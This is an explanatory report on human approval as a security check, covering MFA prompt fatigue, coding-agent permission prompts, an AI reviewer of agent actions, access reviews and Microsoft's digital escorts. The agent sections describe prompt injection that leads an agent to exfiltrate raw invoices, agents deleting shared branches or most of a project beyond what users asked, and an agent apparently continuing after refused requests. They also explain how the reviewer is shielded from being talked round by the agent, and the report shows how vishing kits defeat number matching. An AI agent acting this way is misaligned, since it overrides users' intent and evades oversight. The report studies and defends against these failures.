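Number matching shows that the person approving has the number from the sign-in screen, but not how they got it. A caller who claims to be from the IT department can start a sign-in, read the number aloud and ask the employee to type it. Weinert acknowledges that an attacker could pass on the number through a separate channel, "which the user shouldn't accept". Relying on users to refuse is risky, because someone who had spent several days persuading Cisco's employee by phone to accept a prompt could have given them a number as well.

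An attacker can also use a fake website to show the employee the number. The employee enters their password on a page that looks genuine, the attacker enters it on the real site, and the fake page displays the number that the real site produced. The employee then types that number into the phone, which approves the attacker's session even though the employee paid attention and followed the instructions.

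Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes custom phishing kits, sold as a service, that let a caller change what the victim sees in the browser during the conversation. Okta, which sells sign-in software, found a growing number of attackers using them against its own customers and those of Google, Microsoft and cryptocurrency companies. The caller can match the fake pages to both the script and the real sign-in challenge, so the prompt arrives when the caller has told the victim to expect it. *Okta SSO Accounts Targeted in Vishing Campaign that Uses Custom Phishing-as-a-Service Kits* (Apostol, 2026) states that the kits get past number matching.

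Neither report gives a success rate, so it isn't clear how often employees comply. Calling 500 people takes more effort than sending 500 notifications, so number matching still has value if it forces attackers to call. But more attentive approvers won't solve the remaining problem, because the caller has given them a believable reason for the request and the information on the screen supports it.

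### Limits, context and passkeys

An organisation can also limit how many prompts a person receives before the service locks the account or stops sending them. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of success, reducing the number from 20 to three would lower the chance of at least one acceptance from 18% to 3%. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, since most of the Duo users who accepted an attacker's prompt had received five or fewer. A limit also doesn't stop an attacker from sending one or two prompts to each of several hundred people.

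A refused prompt can still be a sign of a stolen password, because the service sends prompts only after somebody enters the right one. CISA therefore recommends that organisations investigate refusals. Weinert suggests automatically changing the password when a risky sign-in fails to get approval, so that the attacker can't trigger more prompts.

Adding context, such as the sign-in's location and the app it would open, gives the owner something to judge. In the 2021 laboratory study, participants accepted fewer fraudulent prompts when the details differed from their own, but they still accepted most of them. Context is useless when the attacker's details look right. An attacker signing in from the owner's city can produce a prompt with the expected location, which may reassure the owner.

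Passkeys remove the prompt. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on the user's device or in a password manager. To sign in, the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device proves to the website that it holds the key. A thief who enters a stolen password elsewhere can't make the owner's phone display a request to approve. The device also uses the key only with the website where the user registered it, so a lookalike site can't collect a valid response and pass it on.

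This is why CISA treats number matching as an interim measure and urges organisations to adopt "phishing-resistant" methods, such as passkeys. The protection is complete only if the organisation also switches off weaker ways to sign in, because an attacker can choose the push approval if an account accepts either that or a passkey.

Someone still has to register each passkey, and attackers have begun to target that step. In *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment*, Okta describes a kit that callers use against customers of Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service. Okta thinks the callers probably take over an account and trick its owner into approving a passkey that the callers have requested. A single mistaken approval would then let the attacker sign in repeatedly without sending any more prompts.

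Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* reports a similar shift. In 2025, attacks in which attackers registered or took over a trusted device rose by 178%, largely because callers tricked administrators into registering malicious devices. Universities were the most common targets of these device attacks, possibly because they have many unmanaged devices and do little to verify new ones. They were poor targets for attackers who sprayed sign-in attempts across many accounts, though, and Talos notes that most have lockouts and limits on attempts.

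## Permission prompts in AI agents

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code carries out instructions in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing test", by reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Some commands could destroy work or send private data to a stranger, so before running one, the agent displays it and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined.

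These prompts are harder to answer than a sign-in notification, because the user may have to work out what a line of code does. They are also far more frequent. According to Wang and colleagues, a single task, such as reorganising a program's login module, can trigger dozens of prompts.

### How users respond

Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic doesn't say in either post which users or months the figure covers, so the rise may not mean that users became less careful. It also accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

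Users' settings are better evidence that people have stopped checking. A user who is tired of prompts can write an "allow-rule", a standing exception that lets certain commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Some allow-rules are narrow and harmless, such as one for a program that tidies code layout. But Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% let the agent start interpreters such as Python without asking. A rule that allows Python allows almost anything, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes or uploads files.

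It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly half of active users have in effect switched off the check on shell commands, and in the second, about a quarter have. Either way the practice is spreading, because the share of users with allow-rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Other users skip the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The approval rate excludes every command that ran without a prompt. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, users who refused every one they saw would still stop at most 75% of the total.

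Some of these users have lost files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. They judged that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had lacked the information the user needed to judge the request; a few reports had both problems. One person turned off deletion protection in the coding tool Cursor so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

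Faults in the agents' built-in safeguards (218) and mistakes by the AI model (168) each contributed to more of the reports, so better approvers would have prevented only some of the damage. The reports also can't show how often approval fails, because nobody files one when a prompt prevents a disaster.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) examined how software practitioners handle permission prompts, first by interviewing 18 people and then by surveying 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster, and another said he would not read anything with three hours left before a deadline.

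In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, a developer could approve hundreds of harmless requests with little scrutiny and still stop a harmful one. Self-reports can't confirm this, however, because people who click without looking may not remember what they clicked.

### The planted-command study

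Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built workspace, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

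Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, an AI model that approves or blocks permission requests in place of the user. The reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%, compared with 13.6% for the testers.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like the habituation that Vance and colleagues measured, but over a single session rather than three weeks. Part of the decline may instead come from differences between testers. Those who approve everything immediately get through more prompts than those who read them, so careless testers could be over-represented among those who saw the dangerous command late. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the command at random.

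Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the program could stop a command, together they would have caught 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Adding the person to the program would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, and the person would have had to answer every prompt.

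A person is a useful backup only if they catch what the reviewing program misses, and these testers mostly didn't. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the program blocked but only 5.2% of those it let through. Perhaps the commands it missed also looked more innocent to people.

The study has weaknesses. Anthropic makes the automated reviewer, and it published these figures in the post announcing that the reviewer would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and because they were paid to complete a task in an artificial workspace, they may reasonably have assumed that nothing there could do harm. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether all 143 refusals came from testers who recognised the danger or whether some came from testers who occasionally refuse commands anyway.

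Real users might also do worse than the testers, because they see prompts for months rather than for one session and probably encounter dangerous commands much less often than once per session. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that a moderate bias in either direction wouldn't close it. But the testers had no particular reason to be suspicious, and the study doesn't show how well a developer would do if they knew the project and read each command on a live system.

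### How the automated reviewer decides

According to Anthropic's earlier post, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once, as do actions covered by the user's narrow allow-rules. Broad allow-rules, such as the one for Python, don't apply, since they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites, goes to the AI model for review.

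The reviewing model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the command, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. If it blocks the command, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and may change its decision. If it still blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user instead of relying on the reviewing model.

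Suppose a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches" (abandoned lines of work in a project), and the agent tries to delete the branches on the server that the whole team shares. Under its instructions, the reviewer treats an action as authorised only if the user actually asked for it. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion is hard to reverse, so the reviewer should block it. Anthropic took this example from its own incident log.

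The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removed the files and web pages because an attacker can plant instructions in them (prompt injection). A colleague who approves database access has no comparable protection against a persuasive excuse. Removing this material sometimes leaves the reviewer without enough context. If the agent wants to cancel a particular job, for instance, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

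Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 invented attempts to smuggle out data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower reasoning makes the reviewer much less annoying because it wrongly blocks far fewer actions, but it also misses more than twice as many that should be blocked. In a session with 200 reviewed actions, the quick verdict alone would wrongly block 17 on average, and the full process fewer than one. Anthropic accepted this trade-off, which human approvers also face when they decide how suspicious to be. With an automated reviewer, though, an engineer can choose the setting and measure the result.

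The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody noticed the problem afterwards, so they exclude oversteps that nobody noticed. The reviewer may handle those better or worse.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier in the session, and the reviewer took this as permission. Salerno and colleagues warn against this inference, because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference. An automated reviewer that learns from users'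 approvals could learn to approve actions without properly checking them, as users sometimes do.

### Evidence from real use and outside tests

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model scored how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

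These percentages are harder to interpret than the results of the planted test. Users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other, the percentages would differ even if the modes were equally safe. A model did the grading, so any tendency to misjudge what users wanted would also affect the percentages.

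Two outside firms tested the reviewer at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, partly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic never saw, which makes it less likely that the improvement came only from patching the examples it was shown.

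The other firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injections on each of three Claude models working under the reviewer, and none succeeded. With no permission checks, the attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Nearly all of the resistance came from the models, so the test provides little evidence about the reviewer.

There are few wholly independent checks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a stress test by Ji and colleagues in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous. That fits Anthropic's own finding that the reviewer has difficulty determining what a user has agreed to.

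Wang and colleagues argue that better models won't fix this weakness, because users leave a lot unsaid in their instructions and no model can recover a preference that appears nowhere in the text. They also argue that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate an AI reviewer in the same way. Anthropic's reviewer partly avoids this second problem because it isn't shown the pages where an attacker would hide instructions. The first problem remains, but it also applies to human approvers who didn't give the instruction themselves. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that no product they had examined relied on an AI model alone to judge whether an action was safe. By August, Anthropic's default came close to doing so, with a person stepping in only after repeated blocks.

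Users may also not know who is approving an agent's actions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. They concluded that the commercial products often force users to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that they can barely see or control. For example, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking when set to "Needs approval", and they found no way to prevent this while still letting the chatbot use the tool. OpenAI's Codex has a visible switch for its automated reviewer, but the switch applies to every tool in the session.

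Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier post, the company concedes that handing over to the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully examines every action, though there may be few such people, judging by the planted-command results.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid both the stream of prompts and the AI reviewer by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, calendar changes and an airport trip. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks the user had set. The other seven were "overreach", such as reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

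One group of 34 approved or refused each action. Another group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The assistant then followed their rules. Yan assigned the remaining 44 people to an automated reviewer.

People who decided case by case blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while the rules group blocked 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but once Yan counted the time spent writing them, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

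The rules failed because most of them only triggered a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most overreaching actions therefore led to permission requests, and participants approved 133 of those 199 requests. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was understandable, because people didn't know what would come up that day and a blanket "never" might have blocked something useful. In the private information category, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have stopped only two actions, both of them overreaching.

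It's less clear why they then approved so much. People who decided every action approved 40.3% of the same seven requests, compared with 66.8% in the rules group. Part of this gap arises because anyone in the rules group who had chosen "never" saw no prompt and wasn't counted. But even when the requests blocked by "never" rules are included, 60.4% of overreach in the rules group went through, so this can't explain the whole gap. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

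Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. The gap was 25 points among the people assigned at random, so the later recruits don't explain it. The study covers one simulated day with only four broad categories, and more specific rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might have worked better. Unlike the rules in this experiment, developers' allow-rules do settle decisions in advance, but many of them allow the agent to do nearly everything.

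In Yan's automated-reviewer group, the reviewer let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants then approved 46.1% of the overreach. The planted-command study would have gone much worse under such an arrangement. If Anthropic's testers had been able to overrule the reviewer's blocks and had made the same decisions, the arrangement would have stopped only the 137 commands that both rejected, or 13%. People would probably take more care over a command that a program had just flagged, but Yan's participants received only ten prompts each and still approved nearly half of the overreach.

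### Giving the user more to go on

Approvers may also make bad decisions because the prompt doesn't contain the information they need. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. To get permission to replace one word, Codex once showed a long command, with several checks built in, that most people would struggle to read.

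Some harmful actions look harmless in a permission prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note then leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so a user who reads the prompt carefully still has no reason to refuse.

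Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help by showing each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four designs. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests. The simplest design briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the command, and the third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for instance that an attachment came from raw invoice rows.

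| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked and summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the simplest design to the last, and most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising the same information better cut unsafe approvals by about another 8 points, but with 20 people per design, the true effect could be anywhere from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The summary didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the summary.

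The better prompts, which linked to evidence, took twice as long to answer as those with a short description. A developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Volunteers also rated them considerably more demanding. They could tolerate this for 12 decisions, but someone who faces it daily has a strong incentive to stop reading or write an allow-rule. More informative prompts are therefore practical only if the agent asks much less often.

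Hossain and colleagues also tried automatic blocking by the software that supplies the evidence. In tests with a small open AI model, it reduced malicious runs that ended in harm from 52 of 120 to six, while successful legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100. No people took part in the tests, and the software had a complete and trustworthy record of the agent's actions, which real systems often can't provide.

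Taken together, these experiments produced very different human catch rates.

| Study and type of approval | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 50% | 75.8% |
| Yan, every action | 39% | 59.6% |

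People did worst where bad requests were rarest, which is consistent with the low-prevalence effect. The studies also used different people and tasks, so the difference can't all be attributed to rarity. Still, Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than a lounge pass or a misleading filename. The higher figures come from short sessions in which about half of the requests were bad, and developers at work are unlikely to match them.

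### Approving plans, steps or finished work

Claude Code can present a plan before starting a larger task. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

There are good reasons to expect users to think more carefully about a plan than about a permission prompt. A plan is written in ordinary language and describes something the user cares about. Users review few plans, and they do so before the work begins, when changing course is easy. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way, and refusing it delays the result.

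The 39% rejection rate doesn't show how often users caught dangerous plans. Many of those users may simply have wanted a different design, and Anthropic doesn't say how many rejected plans contained anything dangerous. Plans also leave out details that account for much of the danger. "Remove old branches" looks sensible in a plan whether the agent goes on to delete three branches on the user's laptop or 300 on the shared server. Approving the plan can establish what the user wants, but something still has to check that the agent's commands do only that.

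Refusing a single step may not stop an agent from reaching the same end by another route. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, then saw the agent carry on without asking. He couldn't tell whether it was respecting his refusals or getting around them. The researchers suggest that users need a way to reject an approach as well as an action. A user could then rule out anything that requires their password, rather than only blocking access to the file that contains it.

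About half of the surveyed practitioners (52.3%) check the result after the agent finishes. This interrupts them less, but it works only if they can still undo any damage. In 40% of the file reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, some of the loss was permanent.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, to make it safer for users to review an agent's changes after the agent has made them. It keeps those changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It asks for permission in advance mainly when the agent tries to access files outside the project, such as those containing passwords, because reading a secret can't be undone. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that changed and can restore an earlier state.

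The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it treated the damage as normal, but the real files stayed intact until the user decided whether to apply the changes. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS averaged 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often.

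In these tests, a program answered the prompts and no person did the final review. In one of the three remaining cases, a deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. To be protected, the user would have to spot that deletion in a list of changes at the end of the session, when the task appears complete and a single command accepts everything.

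## Approvers who cannot judge: company access reviews and Microsoft's digital escorts

Developers who approve an agent's command usually know the project and remember what they asked for, but approvers inside a large organisation often know much less. In an access review, managers periodically confirm or remove access that people already hold, and a department head may have to decide about permissions for systems they have never opened. Microsoft relied for years on US workers with security clearances to enter foreign engineers' commands into Defense Department systems, and one of those workers admitted that they couldn't tell whether the commands were malicious.

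### How an access review works

People collect access as they change jobs, and employers are slow to take it back. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, give the example of a $7.2 billion trading loss that the bank Société Générale reported in 2008. The employee responsible had moved from a compliance job monitoring trades to a job making them. The bank hadn't removed his old access rights, and he used them to trade far beyond its limits. GitLab's *Access Review Procedure*, the software company's public instructions for its staff, lists catching such leftover access as one benefit of a review.

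To run a review, the company compiles a list of who holds which permissions in each system. Each reviewer, often a department head or the owner of an application, gets the part of the list they are responsible for and marks every line "keep" or "remove". Administrators withdraw the access marked for removal, and auditors can later ask for the completed list as proof that somebody checked. Many companies must run these reviews. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, name the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which governs financial reporting in the United States, and the US health privacy law HIPAA among the rules behind them.

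The lists can be very long. In a doctoral dissertation on access-control policies, Kern (2026) describes a financial services company with 7,344 users, 662 application systems and 290,914 permissions. The permission names may also mean little to the manager reviewing them. A manager who sees that a colleague holds "FIN_AP_RW_02", for example, might guess that it relates to finance, but not that it lets the colleague change suppliers' bank details.

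Knowing whether the colleague had ever used the permission would help, but Kern explains that companies often can't provide this information, because the logs are hard to obtain and employment or privacy rules may restrict them as workplace surveillance. Usage data can also mislead. An accountant may need a permission only once a year, to close the books, and it would look unneeded for the other eleven months.

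A manager who is unsure has good personal reasons to choose "keep". If they remove access that a colleague needs, the colleague can't work, everybody soon knows why, and the manager alone is to blame. Keeping access that nobody needs probably has no consequences. Baumer and colleagues add that the manager shares the blame for such a mistake with everyone who approved the same access in earlier reviews. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, similarly observe that people who make access decisions are "put on the spot", and lean towards business or security depending on their position. Department heads answer mainly for their department's work, so most presumably lean towards business.

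Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions doesn't necessarily make them think. An access manager at an insurance company told Baumer and colleagues that the company had once required a note for each permission reviewed. One user entered question marks in every field, which got past the software's check for empty fields.

### What reviewers decide in practice

The best field data come from a quarterly review at a large European telecommunications company, which Kern and other researchers at the University of Regensburg analysed. The company asked 855 reviewers to make 71,464 decisions about the permissions of 10,891 employees. The reviewers kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided.

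A removal rate of 1.2% may indicate rubber-stamping, depending on how many permissions were unneeded. Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists to estimate the share of unneeded permissions in medium and large organisations, and their average estimate was 22.8%. If that were true of the telecommunications company, its reviewers removed at most about 5% of the unneeded permissions, even if every removal was correct. If only 2% of its permissions were unneeded, they could have removed up to 62% of them.

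The specialists' estimate is weak evidence for choosing between these. The researchers recruited them through personal and professional contacts, and several were consultants whose clients pay them to deal with excess access. The specialists were also estimating for organisations in general. A company that reviews all access each quarter may have less left to remove, unless its reviewers keep approving the same unneeded access.

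A test on one large application gave firmer evidence that some approvals at the company were wrong. The researchers trained a simple model on each reviewer's decisions to predict what that reviewer would do with other permissions. For each approval, they combined the predictions of the other reviewers' models, giving more weight to models based on similar employees and permissions. The program flagged an approval if the combined prediction was clearly against it. It flagged 33 approvals in the test, and specialists who investigated them confirmed that 30 were mistakes.

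Reviewers had approved access that should have been removed, and the company found out only because somebody checked their decisions. Thirty mistakes is a tiny number among more than 34,000 approvals for that application, but it isn't an estimate of the total. The researchers deliberately set the program to flag only the most suspicious cases, so that people would have time to investigate them. The method also can't find a mistake that most reviewers make, because the models would repeat it.

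One of the mistakes shows how an approver can fail without being careless. Two employees had left the company in the previous month. Their manager knew this and marked their permissions for removal. But four of the permissions had gone for review to a system administrator, who kept them because nobody had mentioned the departures. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

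The workload doesn't obviously explain these results either. The reviewers had 84 decisions each on average, though some will have had many more. At eight seconds per decision, 84 decisions take about 11 minutes. At five minutes per decision, they take seven hours, and a reviewer who has to find out what a permission does and ask a colleague about it could easily need five minutes. Whether a review is too big therefore depends on how much the reviewer already knows.

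### Why the knowledge is in the wrong place

Bauer and colleagues found in 2009 that the people who know who should have access often cannot see who has it. They interviewed 13 people who managed access to buildings or computer files at two universities and three non-profit organisations. Some were "policy makers", who decide who should have access, and others were "policy implementers", who operate the system. Implementers could see every permission but often did not know whether it was still justified. Policy makers could judge that, but first had to ask an implementer for a list of permissions.

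Sending out the lists more often didn't solve the problem. One administrator, called David in the study, sent all the policy makers their lists every month to correct. Two other interviewees, Beth and Sara, regularly received such lists and took security seriously, yet reviewed them only once or twice a year. These reviews occasionally turned up people who shouldn't have had access. A company that sent lists monthly and counted each one as a review would record twelve reviews a year when only one or two had taken place.

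The study is small and old. The researchers recruited participants through existing contacts and included no commercial companies, and eight of the eleven interviews were about doors and keys. But the division of knowledge it describes is still familiar to researchers in large companies. Kern writes that a department head might know what tasks employees do and a system administrator might know what a permission does, but the central team responsible for access usually doesn't know either in detail. A decision about "FIN_AP_RW_02" requires both kinds of knowledge, and in most reviews only one person is asked.

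Kern's own work at a pharmaceutical technology company illustrates the effort involved. The researchers used the company's records of past job changes to find 1,157 cases in which someone held a role that people in their position rarely have. The company's specialists looked at a selection and agreed that some of the access was probably excessive. They couldn't say in how many of the 1,157 cases the role was unneeded, because checking would have taken too long.

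### The trouble with vendors' percentages

Much more dramatic figures about rubber-stamping circulate online, mostly from companies that sell access-review software. Multiplier's *Access Reviews That Actually Work*, for instance, opens with reviews in which 40% of decisions turn into "keep" with no real evidence behind them. The writer supports this by saying they have seen the pattern a lot, which may well be true but isn't a measurement. To use the figure, readers would need to know which companies and reviews it covers, and how anyone established what evidence a reviewer had in mind when clicking "keep". Vendors also have an interest in making manual reviews look bad.

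The Baumer study still has value even though two of its four researchers worked for Nexis, which sells the review software used in the study. The researchers published their data and analysis code, and they reported that the feature they were testing did not make reviewers significantly more accurate.

### Testing better ways to run a review

Baumer and colleagues asked 102 students at a German university, most of them studying business computing or IT security, to review access in a fictional marketing department. The students had to decide whether to keep or remove 160 permissions, 80 of which were unneeded. A one-page document explained what each of the department's three teams did and gave enough information to get every decision right. The software preselected "keep" on every line for a third of the students and "remove" for another third. The rest started with nothing selected.

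Judging from the published averages, the students removed about 61 of the 80 unneeded permissions (76%) and wrongly removed about nine of the 80 needed ones. This is far better than anything the field data suggest, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Half of the permissions were unneeded, so the low-prevalence effect was unlikely to have much influence, and no real colleague would complain about a removal. Even so, the students missed about a quarter of the unneeded permissions and kept more permissions overall than they should have. The researchers suspect a general preference for leaving things as they are.

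Preselected answers made the work quicker and less frustrating. Students who started with "keep" on every line averaged 19 minutes, compared with 26 for those who started with nothing selected. Starting with "remove" led students to remove more permissions, an average of 77 rather than 68, but some of the extra removals were mistakes. The students didn't simply accept whatever the software suggested. When the researchers regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer was correct, unneeded permissions made up 17.8% of what students kept after correct suggestions and 23.8% after incorrect ones. Even defaults that were always right or always wrong would therefore have made only a modest difference.

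Students who took longer were generally no more accurate, but the six who finished all 160 decisions in six minutes or less, or about two seconds each, did worse. They averaged 77% on the researchers' combined measure of accuracy, below the 87% they would have scored by keeping everything. One or two of the six clicking at random could account for much of this. Still, a company could reasonably recheck any review that someone completed at that speed.

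An earlier experiment also found that a better interface saved time but did not consistently reduce mistakes. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people who carry out access reviews and concluded that a reviewer needs to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. They built an interface called AuthzMap to meet these needs and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made participants more efficient in five of the seven scenarios tested, but more accurate in only one task and less accurate in another.

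Either result helps a company whose managers are short of time, because they can spend the saved minutes on the difficult lines. But a layout can only arrange the information a company has. If nobody has written down what "FIN_AP_RW_02" does, a manager will finish the list sooner without understanding it any better.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, and ProPublica reports that only citizens with security clearances may access the most sensitive data. Much of Microsoft's technical workforce is in India, China and the European Union. To use these engineers without giving them access, Microsoft had staffing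 companies hire "digital escorts", workers in the United States with security clearances.

An engineer would briefly tell an escort what the job was, such as updating a firewall, installing a bug fix or reading logs to find the cause of a fault. The engineer then supplied the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system with little review. The escort was in effect the approver, since no command ran unless the escort entered it.

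Escorts had the power to refuse, but many lacked the expertise to know when they should, and the engineers they supervised were far more skilled. One escort told ProPublica that escorts were trusting the engineers to mean no harm, but "we really can't tell". A job advertisement that helped the reporter confirm the arrangement offered $18 to $28, presumably per hour, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*, which summarises ProPublica's podcast about the case.

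Suppose an engineer says that a command will update a firewall, and it does, but it also opens a connection to an outside computer. A qualified administrator might notice the unfamiliar address and ask about it. An escort who doesn't know what a normal firewall update looks like sees a plausible description followed by some code. The escort's security clearance doesn't help, because it is evidence that the escort is trustworthy, and the danger comes from the person who wrote the command.

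Microsoft defended the arrangement, saying that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that escorts were trained in protecting sensitive data, preventing harm and using the system's specific commands and controls. It also pointed to Lockbox, an internal process for checking whether a request is safe or raises concerns. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, said it assessed candidates' technical abilities in interviews and trained them.

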